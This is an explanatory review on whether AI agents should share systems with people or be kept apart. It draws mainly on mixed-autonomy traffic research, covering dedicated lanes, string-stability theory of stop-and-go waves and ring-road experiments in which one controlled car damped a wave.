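# Segregating AI Agents from People or Integrating Them: Evidence from Mixed-Autonomy Traffic and Other Shared Systems

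## What it means to segregate or integrate AI agents

An AI agent is a machine that chooses and carries out actions itself. Some agents drive cars, and others are programs that book, buy or trade for a user. Many enter systems that people already use, and whoever runs such a system has to decide whether to keep the agents apart from people or let the two mix. Suppose a highway authority expects that a tenth of the cars on a three-lane road will soon drive themselves. It can reserve one lane for them or let them travel among human drivers. Reserving a lane would give a third of the road to a tenth of the traffic, and each of the other two lanes would have to carry 35 per cent more cars than if all the traffic were spread evenly. If the cars mix in random order, an automated car will follow another automated car only one time in ten, so it can seldom use any ability that depends on following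 one.

Researchers have studied this choice most closely in road traffic, where agents and people already meet in large numbers and where one car's braking affects everyone behind it. In this research, "automated vehicle" can mean anything from an ordinary car whose adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and a set gap to the car ahead to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Findings about cars with adaptive cruise control may therefore not hold for robotaxis.

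### Mixed autonomy and penetration rate

*Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a software framework for simulating partly automated traffic, defines mixed autonomy as the regime between no automation and full automation. The usual measure is the penetration rate, the share of vehicles (or of participants generally) that are automated. Both the definition and the measure require specifying the system's boundary. For example, one car in ten may be automated across a city, but one in four on a motorway within it.

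That rate does not describe how the vehicles are arranged, so *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) describes a simulated mix by both its penetration rate and its "clustering intensity". The model fills a line of traffic one vehicle at a time. A higher clustering intensity makes each vehicle more likely to be of the same type as its neighbour, but does not change the expected share of automated vehicles. At a penetration rate of 10 per cent, the automated cars may be scattered singly or may travel in strings. A reserved lane is an extreme case of clustering, in which the authority separates the automated cars from the others without changing their share.

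In a segregated design, agents use a separate space, time slot or channel from people. In an integrated design, agents and people use the same space under the same or similar rules.

### Forms and degrees of separation

Japan has tried separating self-driving trucks from other traffic by both space and time. The Japan Times (2025) reported the transport ministry's plan to give the trucks priority on about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway from March 2025, in one of the three lanes in each direction, from 10 p.m. on weekdays to 5 a.m. the next morning. Ordinary drivers could still enter the lane, but the ministry asked them not to obstruct the test trucks, which carried markings. Separation by time can also be much finer. For example, the operator of a trading venue can delay automated orders by a fixed fraction of a second so that speed alone gives no advantage.

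Separation by channel means that agents and people reach the same service through different interfaces. Software agents now have their own protocols, including Agent2Agent, which carries messages between agents, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. A person who books a hotel on a website may never interact with an agent that books through such a protocol.

All of these come in degrees. For motorways, *Design and operation of dedicated lanes for connected and automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of boundary that a US consortium set out in the 1990s: a painted stripe, an empty buffer of 0.6 to 4.3 metres, and a physical barrier such as a concrete wall. The rules also vary. An authority can require automated cars to stay in their lane or only allow them to use it, and it can admit human drivers who pay a toll. More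 separation has drawbacks, even for the automated cars. A wall keeps other drivers from cutting in, but it also traps a vehicle that has to get out in an emergency, and the authority cannot open a walled lane to everyone outside rush hour.

Such details together determine what Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call permeability. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they propose a "sandbox economy" in which AI agents trade with one another, and define its permeability as the extent to which developments inside it can influence the outside, and vice versa. On a road, permeability is how much events in the automated lane affect the other lanes, and the reverse.

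The height of a barrier is a poor guide to how well it separates agents from people. Automated cars behind a concrete wall usually still have to cross the ordinary lanes to reach an exit, and they may occupy a lane that other drivers used to have. Even seeing automated cars can change how people drive. Razmi Rad and colleagues cite driving-simulator studies in which people who drove beside tightly spaced strings of automated cars began to follow the car ahead of them more closely. Online, an agent that books the last hotel room through its own interface leaves none for the person using the website. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that anyone could seal such a boundary completely and still have something useful, since the value of an agent economy lies in its dealings with people. They also point out that the boundary's permeability results from many actors' choices and that no single actor controls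 it. A highway authority has unusually strong control because it can repaint its own road.

### The case for each design

One argument for segregating AI agents is that it simplifies their surroundings. Coyner and Bittner note in *Automated Vehicles and Infrastructure Enablers* (2025), a report for the engineering body SAE, that a dedicated lane is a simpler place to drive than a road shared with human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists. The road operator can simplify the lane further. A Japanese trial of self-driving trucks, for example, was to include roadside equipment that warns trucks of construction work beyond the range of their sensors and helps them merge (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Start of Demonstrations for Self-driving Trucks on the New Tomei Expressway*, 2025).

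Segregation can also contain failures, because fewer people are exposed when an agent fails in a lane or market of its own. Containment matters more the faster the agents are, and a boundary provides it in advance. Tomašev and colleagues observe that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often cannot oversee them in real time and must put safeguards in place beforehand.

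Segregation also lets machines coordinate in ways that would be dangerous next to a human driver. Cars that signal their braking to each other can travel in a platoon, a line of cars with very short time headways (the seconds between one car passing a point and the next car passing it). Halving the headway doubles the number of cars a lane can carry per hour. In one review that Razmi Rad and colleagues cite, headways ranged from 0.3 to 2.0 seconds between two connected automated cars and from 0.7 to 2.4 seconds between two human-driven cars. Because these ranges overlap so much, the gain depends on how closely the manufacturer or regulator lets the cars follow.

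Some advocates see reserved lanes mainly as a temporary measure during the transition to automated cars. The US National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP) studied them partly because an exclusive lane might encourage people to buy automated cars. *Freeway network design with exclusive lanes for automated vehicles* (2019) recommends starting on freeways, which have fewer conflicts than city streets, and giving automated cars their own lanes there while the technology matures and other drivers get used to it.

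Integrating automated vehicles into ordinary traffic avoids the need to pave new lanes or close existing ones to other cars. *Dedicated lanes for connected and automated vehicles*, a simulation study, says that reserved lanes would help platoons form, but also that new lanes are expensive to pave and that closing an existing lane to ordinary traffic reduces capacity while few cars are automated.

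A few automated cars can also help people who do not own one. Human drivers in dense traffic produce stop-and-go waves, bands of braking that travel backwards along the road, often with no outside cause. An automated car that drives more smoothly can damp such a wave for everybody behind it, and a single car has done so on a circular test track. In simulations of single-lane, multi-lane and intersection traffic by Wu and colleagues, automating 5 to 10 per cent of the vehicles raised the average speed of the whole system by at least 40 per cent over human driving. Confining automated cars to a reserved lane would give up this benefit, because they would no longer be in the traffic where the waves form.

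Finally, segregation keeps automated cars and people from getting practice with each other. Most automated cars will at some point have to leave the motorway and deal with cyclists, delivery vans and drivers who wave them through, and a car that has driven only among other machines has no experience of this. People also have to find out what an automated car does when someone cuts in front of it, which is hard to learn if they never share a road with one.

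### Why the transition is a problem of its own

The move to full automation could take decades, according to *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management* (2020), a survey of junctions where computers coordinate the crossing of automated cars. The survey also finds that these systems are, with few exceptions, incompatible with human drivers. In one common scheme, each car reserves a slot in time and space, which a human driver can neither request nor keep to precisely enough. A junction that works very well when every car is automated may therefore not work at all when 95 per cent are.

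For a long time, few researchers studied roads with substantial numbers of both human-driven and automated cars. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, divide deployment into four phases (all human, mostly human, mostly automated, all automated) and report that the vast majority of studies covered cases near the two extremes, either one automated car among human drivers or a platoon of automated cars that hardly meets any human drivers. Wu and colleagues explain why such mixed traffic is harder to handle. Engineers can compare a single automated car with a competent human driver, and on a fully automated road they know how every vehicle will behave. In mixed traffic, they control only some of the vehicles, observe only part of the traffic, and have no reliable model of the human drivers. Matching human performance is also no longer a sensible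 target, because human driving causes stop-and-go waves.

The effect of a partial share of automated cars also cannot be estimated by linear interpolation between the results at 0 and 100 per cent. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) raised the automated share in simulation in steps of 25 per cent, with a time headway of 1.5 seconds, and found that capacity improved only slightly until nearly all the cars were automated, because the variable behaviour of the remaining human drivers limited the gain. Wu and colleagues found a large gain at 5 to 10 per cent, but they measured average speed, which they had trained their cars to raise for the system as a whole, rather than capacity, the largest flow a road can carry. *Freeway network design with exclusive lanes for automated vehicles* cites findings that small numbers of automated vehicles reduced average speeds on urban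 roads with signals, pedestrians and cyclists. They also weakened string stability, the property that a disturbance shrinks as it passes from each car to the one behind. A small share of automated cars can thus help a great deal, make almost no difference or do some harm, and much depends on the road, how the cars drive and what the researcher measures.

Which design works better also depends on the share of cars that are automated. Razmi Rad and colleagues found no lane policy that suits every share. In the studies they reviewed, the share above which a reserved lane improves traffic ranged from 15 to 50 per cent. Coyner and Bittner likewise report that simulations and economic analysis do not yet justify widespread dedicated lanes, although some US states and cities are developing them for limited uses. An authority with a tenth of its cars automated is below that whole range, but it is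 also building for the share it will have in ten or twenty years. If reserved lanes persuade people to buy automated cars, its decision will affect that future share.

Designs can also change for reasons unrelated to the share of agents. California let Waymo's driverless cars use its freeways alongside other traffic, then excluded them, a form of segregation that gives the agents no lane of their own. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban from 11 November 2026 after two incidents. In one, three cars drove into an active construction closure; in the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department said it acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo replied that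 the construction incidents had involved no collisions or injuries, and said it was working with the state to resume freeway service.

### Driving as a model for other agents

Cooperative AI studies how machines and people can work together for joint benefit. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) chose self-driving vehicles as one of two opening examples in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, because the technical possibilities were close at hand and drivers face many cooperation problems at once. All drivers want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to get ahead.

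Dafoe and colleagues use driving to illustrate four things that cooperation requires: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. An automated car needs to understand, for instance, whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It also needs to communicate, and they ask whether it will understand a police officer's wave. The California incident with the highway patrol has made that question less hypothetical. Commitment matters when one driver would make room for another only if the other could promise to cross the lane without staying in it. Institutions such as congestion pricing can leave drivers as a whole better off than if each acted alone. None of the four is specific to cars, and Wu and colleagues expected that methods like theirs might also help with household robots and automated personal assistants.

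The analogy with traffic is weakest where it depends on physics. A car has mass and takes time to stop, so trouble on a road spreads from one vehicle to the next at a pace that people can often follow. Software agents have no such limit. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) stresses that they are also easy to duplicate. This makes a penetration rate harder to define. One can count cars, but the share of agents in an online market may differ considerably depending on whether one counts accounts, messages or money.

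Road users also share a rulebook, at least within one country. To test what happens without one, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. When put in the same simulated scenes, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers built in the clash deliberately, and the models are long out of date, so the figures are not a forecast. But they do show that two agents can each follow their own rules correctly and together block an ambulance. Software agents from different companies often have no shared rulebook to prevent this.

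The other difference is that AI agents can be harder to recognise than automated vehicles. A driver can see a robotaxi's sensors or the markings on a Japanese test truck and leave more room. An agent that writes a message or places an order can look exactly like a person, and people cannot adapt to an agent they have not noticed. A rule that reserves a space for one group is also hard to enforce when nobody can tell who belongs to it, which is one reason Tomašev and colleagues want agents to carry verifiable credentials. Because of these differences, the mechanisms found on roads are more likely to apply elsewhere than the numbers are. A turning point of 30 per cent for a motorway lane, for example, does not imply a similar figure for a marketplace.

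### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers the whole question. Simulation reaches furthest, but Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, warn that popular simulators move the surrounding cars by simple rules or replay recorded trips, and a replayed driver cannot react to the automated car beside it. Di and Shi add that companies do not reveal how their test cars drive, so academics have to assume it. Other methods fill some of these gaps:

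- Theory explains why a disturbance grows or shrinks along a line of cars, and which assumptions the answer rests on.
- Closed-track experiments show cause and effect with real drivers and real cars, on a very simple road.
- Open-highway trials test whether an effect survives ordinary traffic, which researchers cannot hold still.
- Calculations and simulations compare reserved and shared lanes at every penetration rate, including rates that no road has reached.
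- Driving-simulator studies measure how people change their driving around automated cars, without putting anyone at risk.
- Group experiments with people and software agents test whether a few agents alter how a group coordinates when there is no road involved.
- Observation of deployed cars and software agents records what happens outside the laboratory, including failures that no experimenter thought to try, though it seldom isolates the cause.

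## Theory: how one automated car can calm many human drivers

Stop-and-go waves can form because drivers react late and then overcorrect. Suppose a line of cars is travelling at a steady speed and the first driver slows by a few kilometres an hour. The second driver takes a moment to notice and brake, and meanwhile the gap between the two cars shrinks. The gap is now too short even for the lower speed, so the second driver has to go slower than the first to widen it. The third driver therefore faces a larger slowdown, reacts just as late and has to slow even more. Far enough back, a driver has to stop. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others arrive at its rear, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

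*Virtual Rings on Highways* (Molnár, Hopka and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation of such a line, in which 11 human drivers followed a leader that braked, recovered and then cruised. Each driver had a delay of 0.8 seconds, and drivers further back slowed down more. The drivers were identical, so no single bad driver caused the slowdown to grow. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) also shows waves appearing and persisting among 22 simulated cars on a ring road. Waves form even without lane changes, slip roads or differences between drivers, although these can make them worse.

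### A model of one driver following another

Most of the theory uses a car-following model, an equation for how a driver accelerates in response to the car ahead. A common version has two terms:

acceleration = c × (speed of car ahead − own speed) + b × (V(gap) − own speed)

The first term moves the driver's speed towards that of the car ahead, with strength c. The second moves it towards V(gap), the speed drivers want at the current gap, with strength b. For example, if b is 0.5 per second and the car ahead is going at the same speed, a driver going 2 metres per second slower than desired accelerates at 1 metre per second squared.

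V rises unevenly with the gap. *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Wang and Li, 2018) gives an example in which drivers want to stand still at gaps below 5 metres and to travel at 30 metres per second at gaps above 35 metres. Between these gaps, V follows an S-shaped curve. Its slope, V′, is the increase in desired speed for each extra metre of gap. The slope is zero on an empty road and peaks at about 1.6 per second halfway up the curve. Waves are therefore a problem in fairly dense traffic.

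The lag in the equation arises because drivers control their acceleration, so their speed takes time to change. The equation has no explicit reaction time, but Molnár and colleagues add a separate delay, which forces drivers to correct more sharply.

### When a disturbance grows

Whether a line of cars is string stable depends on b, c and V′. To find the condition, let the speed of the car ahead rise and fall slightly and regularly around a steady value, with a frequency of ω radians per second. The follower's speed then varies at the same frequency but by a different amount. The model gives the square of the ratio between the two amounts:

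(b²V′² + c²ω²) ÷ ((bV′ − ω²)² + (b + c)²ω²)

The disturbance does not grow if this ratio is at most 1. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves the requirement that ω² + b² + 2bc − 2bV′ be zero or more. Slow disturbances are the hardest to satisfy, because they make ω² almost zero. Dropping that term and dividing by b gives the condition for every frequency:

b + 2c ≥ 2V′

If b = 0.5, c = 0.1 and V′ = 0.6, all per second, the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 1.2, so waves grow. Drivers could prevent this by responding more strongly to speed differences or by correcting their speed faster. They could also make their desired speed less sensitive to the gap, which in practice means leaving more room. If drivers aim for a constant time gap, V′ is 1 divided by that gap, so 0.6 per second corresponds to a time gap of about 1.7 seconds.

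Automation does not guarantee string stability. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) fitted a model of this form to a 2015 luxury electric car with adaptive cruise control. They ran 18 tests in which the car followed a lead car driving set speed patterns, using the shortest and longest gap settings. The best-fitting model did not meet the string stability condition at either setting. The researchers did not compare the system with human drivers, who may do worse. A longer time gap can make such a system stable, but fewer cars can then pass per hour.

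The formula also gives the growth at each frequency. With the values above, only disturbances with a period longer than about 13 seconds grow:

| Period of the disturbance | One driver multiplies it by | Ten drivers multiply it by |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.34 | less than 0.001 |
| 13 seconds | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 18 seconds | 1.10 | 2.6 |
| 31 seconds | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 63 seconds | 1.01 | 1.1 |

The effect of briefly tapping the brakes fades within a few cars, but slowing gently over several seconds can cause a jam.

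### How one car makes up for many

Because these factors multiply along the line, one car that strongly damps a disturbance can compensate for many drivers who each amplify it a little. Suppose, for illustration, that each human driver multiplies a disturbance by 1.05 and an automated car multiplies it by 0.4. Eighteen human drivers enlarge the disturbance to 2.41 times its original size, and the automated car reduces it to 0.96 times. With a nineteenth human driver, the disturbance would grow slightly, to 1.01 times its original size. In this example, one automated car in every 19, or just over 5 per cent, is enough to keep disturbances from growing.

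Each pair of factors applies to only one frequency. The human factor of 1.05 matches the 31-second row of the table. At 18 seconds the human factor is 1.10, and an automated car with a factor of 0.4 could compensate for only nine drivers. The automated car's factor also varies with frequency. It must approach 1 for very slow changes, because a car that follows traffic must eventually match the speed of that traffic. A successful design keeps the combined factor at or below 1 at every frequency.

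A reserved lane removes the automated cars, and their factor of 0.4, from the human lanes. In a shared lane, the order of the cars does not change the final product, but it does change how large the disturbance gets along the way. If four automated cars travel together behind 24 human drivers, the disturbance reaches them at 3.2 times its original size. If they are spread evenly, the disturbance passes six human drivers before each automated car and grows by about a third each time.

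### What theorists have proved about a single car

Cui, Seibold and colleagues asked how many human drivers one automated car could stabilise in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle* (2017). They studied a single-lane ring road because it has no ends to complicate the mathematics and keeps the number of cars per kilometre fixed. A ring of n cars with one automated car also corresponds to an endless road on which every nth car is automated. A disturbance on the ring travels backwards from car to car until it returns to where it started, and traffic is stable if every disturbance eventually dies away.

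They proved that one automated car can stabilise a ring with any number of human drivers, without changing how those people drive. The car only needs to follow the same equation as the human drivers, with one extra term that pulls it towards the steady speed of the whole ring. To do this, it needs to know that steady speed and the gap and speed difference to the car ahead. However, the pull has to grow exponentially with the number of human drivers. With the driver values used above, a pull of about 2.9 per second gives the factor of 0.4 at 31 seconds. A car with that pull could compensate for 14 human drivers, not 18, across all frequencies.

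Zheng and colleagues analysed the same kind of ring and found that the automated car cannot enlarge every gap, because the gaps always add up to the length of the ring. They proved that the car can still stabilise the traffic, whatever values describe the human drivers. If it follows a little more closely, the human drivers gain the space it gives up and want to go faster. In the simulations, traffic speed rose by more than 6 per cent with 5 per cent of the cars automated. The gain is limited because the automated car's gap cannot fall below zero and must stay well above it for safety. The controller also needs to know the gap and speed of every car on the ring, which is more information than Cui and colleagues' simple rule needs.

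### Why the theorem does not scale

One car plainly could not calm a ring road hundreds of kilometres long, and Cui and colleagues say that their result contradicts common sense. They explain that mathematical stability concerns only what happens eventually. A disturbance that begins just behind the automated car has to pass through every human driver before the automated car can act on it. They simulated this with 44 cars and four strengths of control. Stronger control removed more of the disturbance once it arrived, but had no effect on how large it had grown by then. If each driver amplified the disturbance by the illustrative factor of 1.05, it would be almost eight times its original size when it reached the automated car.

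On a real road, new disturbances arise all the time. When Cui and colleagues added continuous random noise to the model, each car's typical deviation from the steady speed grew exponentially with its distance behind the automated car. They concluded that the practical limit was probably 20 to 40 vehicles per automated car, or a penetration rate of roughly 2.5 to 5 per cent. This range is an estimate from simulations with one set of driver values, whereas the result for any number of drivers is proven.

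A second limit is that the car's sensors, engine and brakes restrict how it can respond. Bahavarnia and Taha (2024), in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, put upper and lower bounds on the automated car's responses to gaps and speeds, so one car can stabilise only a finite number of human drivers. In their example, one automated car can stabilise up to 184 human drivers, and 400 would need three automated cars.

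Even 184 is far too optimistic. It comes from a solution in which the automated car almost ignores the gap ahead, and the researchers' formula implies that this gap would take minutes to recover after a disturbance. Each human driver in the example multiplies the most troublesome disturbance by about 1.024, so one that began right behind the automated car would be about 80 times as large after the other 183 drivers. It would become too large for the mathematics of small disturbances long before that. The researchers describe a "huge gap" between their theoretical results and real conditions.

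The necessary penetration rate depends heavily on the bounds. Bahavarnia and Taha's later paper, *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), kept the same values for human drivers but required the automated cars to respond to the gap 80 times as strongly as the earlier minimum. Under the earlier stability test, the rate rose from 0.5 to 15 per cent. A more exact test for a ring of limited size reduced the requirement slightly, to four automated cars for 24 human drivers.

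Under the exact test, one automated car was enough for 12 human drivers, whereas the older test required three. But with one car the vehicles strayed 28 per cent further from their steady positions than with three, and a measure of how much error the system could tolerate before becoming unstable fell by 92 per cent. The smallest number of automated cars that passes a stability test may therefore leave almost no margin for a wrong estimate of how people drive.

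### Assumptions that fail on real roads

These proofs describe a single lane with no overtaking. Wang, Acedo Aguilar and Velez-Reyes (2025), in *Traffic Smoothing Through Automated Vehicle Control with Optimal Parameter Selection*, defend the usual practice of treating lane changes as outside disturbances to a single-lane model. This is reasonable if lane changes are rare, but on a busy motorway they also change who follows whom and how many human drivers are behind each automated car. Drivers can leave the lane that the automated car is calming, or move into it because it is calmer.

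Most of the proofs also assume identical drivers. Bahavarnia and Taha (2026) instead let each driver's three response values vary at random by up to 15 per cent. Calming the 24 human drivers then took five automated cars instead of four. This suggests that moderate differences between drivers make the task harder but still possible, although real drivers may differ by much more.

A third assumption is that people drive the same way however many automated cars are present, so b, c and the curve V don't change. If people start to follow more closely after driving beside closely spaced automated cars, V′ increases and b + 2c has to be larger to keep traffic stable. An automated car could then damp waves while the drivers around it became more likely to cause them. People might instead learn to drive more smoothly, and the theory cannot predict which will happen.

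The mathematics also covers only small departures from a steady speed. It can show that a wave will not grow out of nearly smooth traffic, but it cannot show that an automated car can break up a jam in which cars are already stopping. Track experiments have tested that.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) lists further difficulties on motorways. The steady speed, which is easy to define on a ring, is usually unknown and has to be estimated. Models of traffic are imprecise, and sensors sometimes lose the car ahead on a bend or a slope. Wang and colleagues avoid having to estimate the steady speed with a controller that uses only the gap and the speed difference to the car ahead, which on-board sensors can measure. In simulations of ten vehicles, it reduced speed oscillations by up to 47 per cent and fuel use by up to 2.7 per cent. The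 smoothing effect grew with the share of automated vehicles. The controller performed slightly worse than an earlier one that needed to know the steady speed.

### The gap in front of the automated car

A car can pass on a smaller slowdown only by slowing less than the car ahead, which uses up some of the gap between them. Suppose the speed of the car ahead rises and falls by 2 metres per second over 31 seconds, and the automated car passes on 0.4 of that change. Its gap must then vary by at least 6 metres either side of the average, compared with less than 4 metres for the human driver in the earlier example. The automated car therefore needs a larger reserve of space, or at times has to let a large gap open. In Wang and colleagues' safety condition, too, the maximum strength of the smoothing term is proportional to the spare gap at the start.

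Other drivers may cut into that space. Each one who does shrinks it and may force the automated car to brake, which starts a new disturbance. For this reason, Cui and colleagues assumed that the automated car keeps the same average gap as a human driver. A ring road makes the problem look easier than it is. As Molnár and colleagues point out, an automated car that slows on a ring eventually slows the car ahead as well. On a straight road, the car ahead drives away and the gap widens.

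Molnár and colleagues propose that the automated car should also respond to traffic behind it. In their design, a human-driven car further back transmits its speed by radio, and the automated car responds to that speed as well as to the gap and speed of the car ahead. In their simulation of a braking leader, one car in four had to be automated to stop the slowdown from growing if the automated cars responded only to the car ahead. With feedback from a car ten places behind, a single automated car among 12 vehicles (about 8 per cent) was enough to make the last car slow less than the leader. The driver who transmits the speed also benefits, with energy savings of 6 to 8 per cent when at least 14 places behind the automated car.

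Both shares are above the 2.5 to 5 per cent that Cui and colleagues' estimate implies, which could be because the models differ. Molnár and colleagues include delays for people and machines, and do not give the automated car a steady speed to aim for. They also show that a car responding only to what is ahead cannot stabilise an endless line of drivers who each amplify disturbances. This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' theorem, which covers a finite number of drivers and allows the control to get stronger as that number increases.

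Feedback from behind reduces the number of automated cars needed, but an automated car still needs space. Its gap varied more with the feedback than without it, although it stayed far from a collision. The traffic string was also not stable in the strict sense. For one moderate choice of settings, no strength of feedback made it stable once four human drivers followed the automated car, so the result with 12 vehicles shows only a milder slowdown in one braking event. When the automated car did not have to respond to the position of a car ahead, stable settings existed even with ten human drivers behind it.

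Molnár and colleagues suggest that drivers will be less inclined to overtake a car that takes their interests into account. Their model has only one lane, so it cannot test this. The feedback also might not deter drivers in the next lane, who don't benefit from the smoother traffic behind the automated car and see only a space they could move into.

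## Closed-track experiments with human drivers and automated cars

Sugiyama and colleagues were the first to show with real cars that a jam can form on a road with no obstacle. *An accident?* (2008), a news report on their experiment, describes 22 drivers aiming for 30 kilometres an hour on a single-lane circular track 230 metres long. The cars started evenly spaced, but small differences in speed grew until a jam formed and travelled backwards around the track.

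Some of the same researchers later varied the number of cars in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013). Students drove between 10 and 40 identical small cars around a 314-metre ring marked out inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more, although with 28 to 30 it could also flow freely for a time. The threshold was therefore between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. On Japanese expressways it is only about 25, because cars there travel three times as fast and need about three times the room. Jams on the ring moved backwards at about 20 kilometres an hour, much as they do on expressways.

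These results come mostly from the second day of the experiment. On the first day the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not become more uneven as cars joined, even with 40 on the ring. Tadaki and colleagues left most of that day's sessions out of their analysis. Density alone evidently does not produce a wave, and cautious drivers can avoid one without an automated car.

### One controlled car on a ring

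Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the Japanese set-up with American cars and used one of them to remove the wave. The ring was 260 metres around and held 21 cars in Experiments A and B and 22 in Experiment C. The cars averaged about 5 metres long, which left gaps of about 7 metres. A computer could control the speed of one car, a modified Ford Escape hybrid, but a trained driver always steered it. University employees drove the others.

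Each experiment lasted 7 to 10 minutes and began with people driving every car. A wave appeared each time, and the researchers let it run for at least 45 seconds before the special car changed its behaviour. A camera in the middle of the ring recorded every car's position, and devices plugged into the cars recorded fuel use.

In Experiment A, the car followed a rule called FollowerStopper. The rule asks for a fixed desired speed whenever the gap ahead is large enough and for a lower speed when it is not. It uses three threshold gaps, which are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres when the car is not closing in on the one ahead. If it is closing in, each threshold gets longer:

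threshold = base gap + (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The decelerations are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 metres per second squared respectively. When the gap is above the longest threshold, the car drives at its desired speed. As the gap shrinks from the longest threshold to the middle one, the commanded speed falls steadily from the desired speed to the speed of the car ahead. Between the middle and shortest thresholds it falls from there to zero, and below the shortest the car must stop.

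Suppose the desired speed is 7.5 metres per second and the car ahead is doing 5. The controlled car is 12 metres behind and doing 8, perhaps because someone has just lowered its desired speed, so it is closing at 3 metres per second. The thresholds are then 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. The 12-metre gap is 43 per cent of the way from the middle threshold to the longest, so the command is 5 + 0.43 × 2.5, or about 6.1 metres per second. The car starts slowing early, but not yet to the speed of the car ahead. With the same gap and no closing speed, the command would be 7.5 metres per second.

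FollowerStopper therefore has no preferred gap to restore. The controlled car lets the gap widen when the car ahead speeds away, and uses up the extra space when the car ahead slows down. This resembles the pull towards a steady speed in Cui and colleagues' proof, and it has the same weakness, because someone has to supply the right speed. In Experiment A, the researchers chose it by watching the traffic.

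For each experiment, the table compares the first interval that had a wave with the best interval under control. Stern and colleagues counted a deceleration as hard braking if it exceeded a threshold, which they set separately for each experiment from its uncontrolled wave.

| Measure | A: FollowerStopper | B: trained human driver | C: controller with no outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | 3.31 to 0.64 (−80.8%) | 2.36 to 1.19 (−49.5%) | 3.85 to 1.74 (−54.7%) |
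| Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 to 14.1 (−42.5%) | 21.8 to 17.0 (−22.1%) | 29.0 to 20.9 (−28.1%) |
| Hard braking (events per vehicle-kilometre) | 8.58 to 0.12 (−98.6%) | 9.50 to 2.27 (−76.2%) | 9.66 to 2.47 (−74.4%) |
| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 to 2,085 (+14.1%) | 1,828 to 2,008 (+9.8%) | 1,755 to 1,711 (−2.5%) |

One car in 21 is a penetration rate of just under 5 per cent, at the top of the range Cui and colleagues estimated from simulations. That car also broke up a wave that had already fully formed, a case their mathematics does not cover.

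### Choosing the right speed

The researchers changed the controlled car's desired speed several times in Experiment A. At 6.5 metres per second, the wave weakened but did not disappear, and throughput fell slightly. Traffic was much smoother at 7.0 and best at 7.5, because the controlled car then almost exactly matched the average speed of the traffic and rarely had to slow down. At 8.0, it was faster than the traffic, so it kept catching up with the car ahead and braking, and the wave came back. Hard braking rose from 0.12 to 2.50 events per vehicle-kilometre. The wave faded again when the researchers lowered the speed to 7.5, and it returned after they switched the controller off.

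An error of half a metre per second, less than 2 kilometres an hour, was enough to bring the wave back. On the ring, an observer could correct the speed, but the right speed is much harder to know on a motorway.

The headline figures for Experiment A, a 42.5 per cent fall in fuel use and a 14.1 per cent rise in throughput, also come from its best 55 seconds. During the second spell at 7.5 metres per second, which began with a wave still present, fuel use was 32 per cent below its level in the first wave and throughput was up by 6 per cent. After the researchers switched the controller off, throughput averaged 2,133 vehicles an hour, more than in any controlled interval, even though a wave was forming again. The gain in throughput is therefore less certain than the reductions in braking and fuel use.

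Experiment C tested whether the controller could work without an observer. It set the desired speed to the car's own average over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, and added up to 1 metre per second when the gap ahead exceeded 7 metres, to help the car catch up. The original wave disappeared, but a second one formed while the controller was running, and the controller had to damp that too. Before any wave appeared, the ring carried 2,160 vehicles an hour. The wave cut this to 1,755. The controller made people's journeys smoother and cheaper, but it did not make them faster or restore the original flow.

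### The driving rule and the instructions

Human drivers controlled the speed of every car in Experiment B. A researcher who had practised beforehand drove the special car and at first followed the car ahead, as the other drivers did. Once a wave had formed, it shrank as he followed instructions to average 14 miles an hour, and later 16, unless safety required him to go slower. When he went back to closing gaps, hard braking returned to 9.43 events per vehicle-kilometre, almost exactly its level before he began aiming for those speeds.

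How the car drove therefore mattered more than whether a machine drove it. Stern and colleagues also describe an earlier demonstration with five cars, in which the first car deliberately slowed down. The third car had already left a large gap, so it kept its speed and absorbed the disturbance. Automation helps because a computer can follow such a rule all day without getting bored or giving in to the urge to close the gap. FollowerStopper did better than the human driver on all four measures, but with only one run of each, the difference may be partly chance. The human also had a coarser target, in miles an hour on a speedometer.

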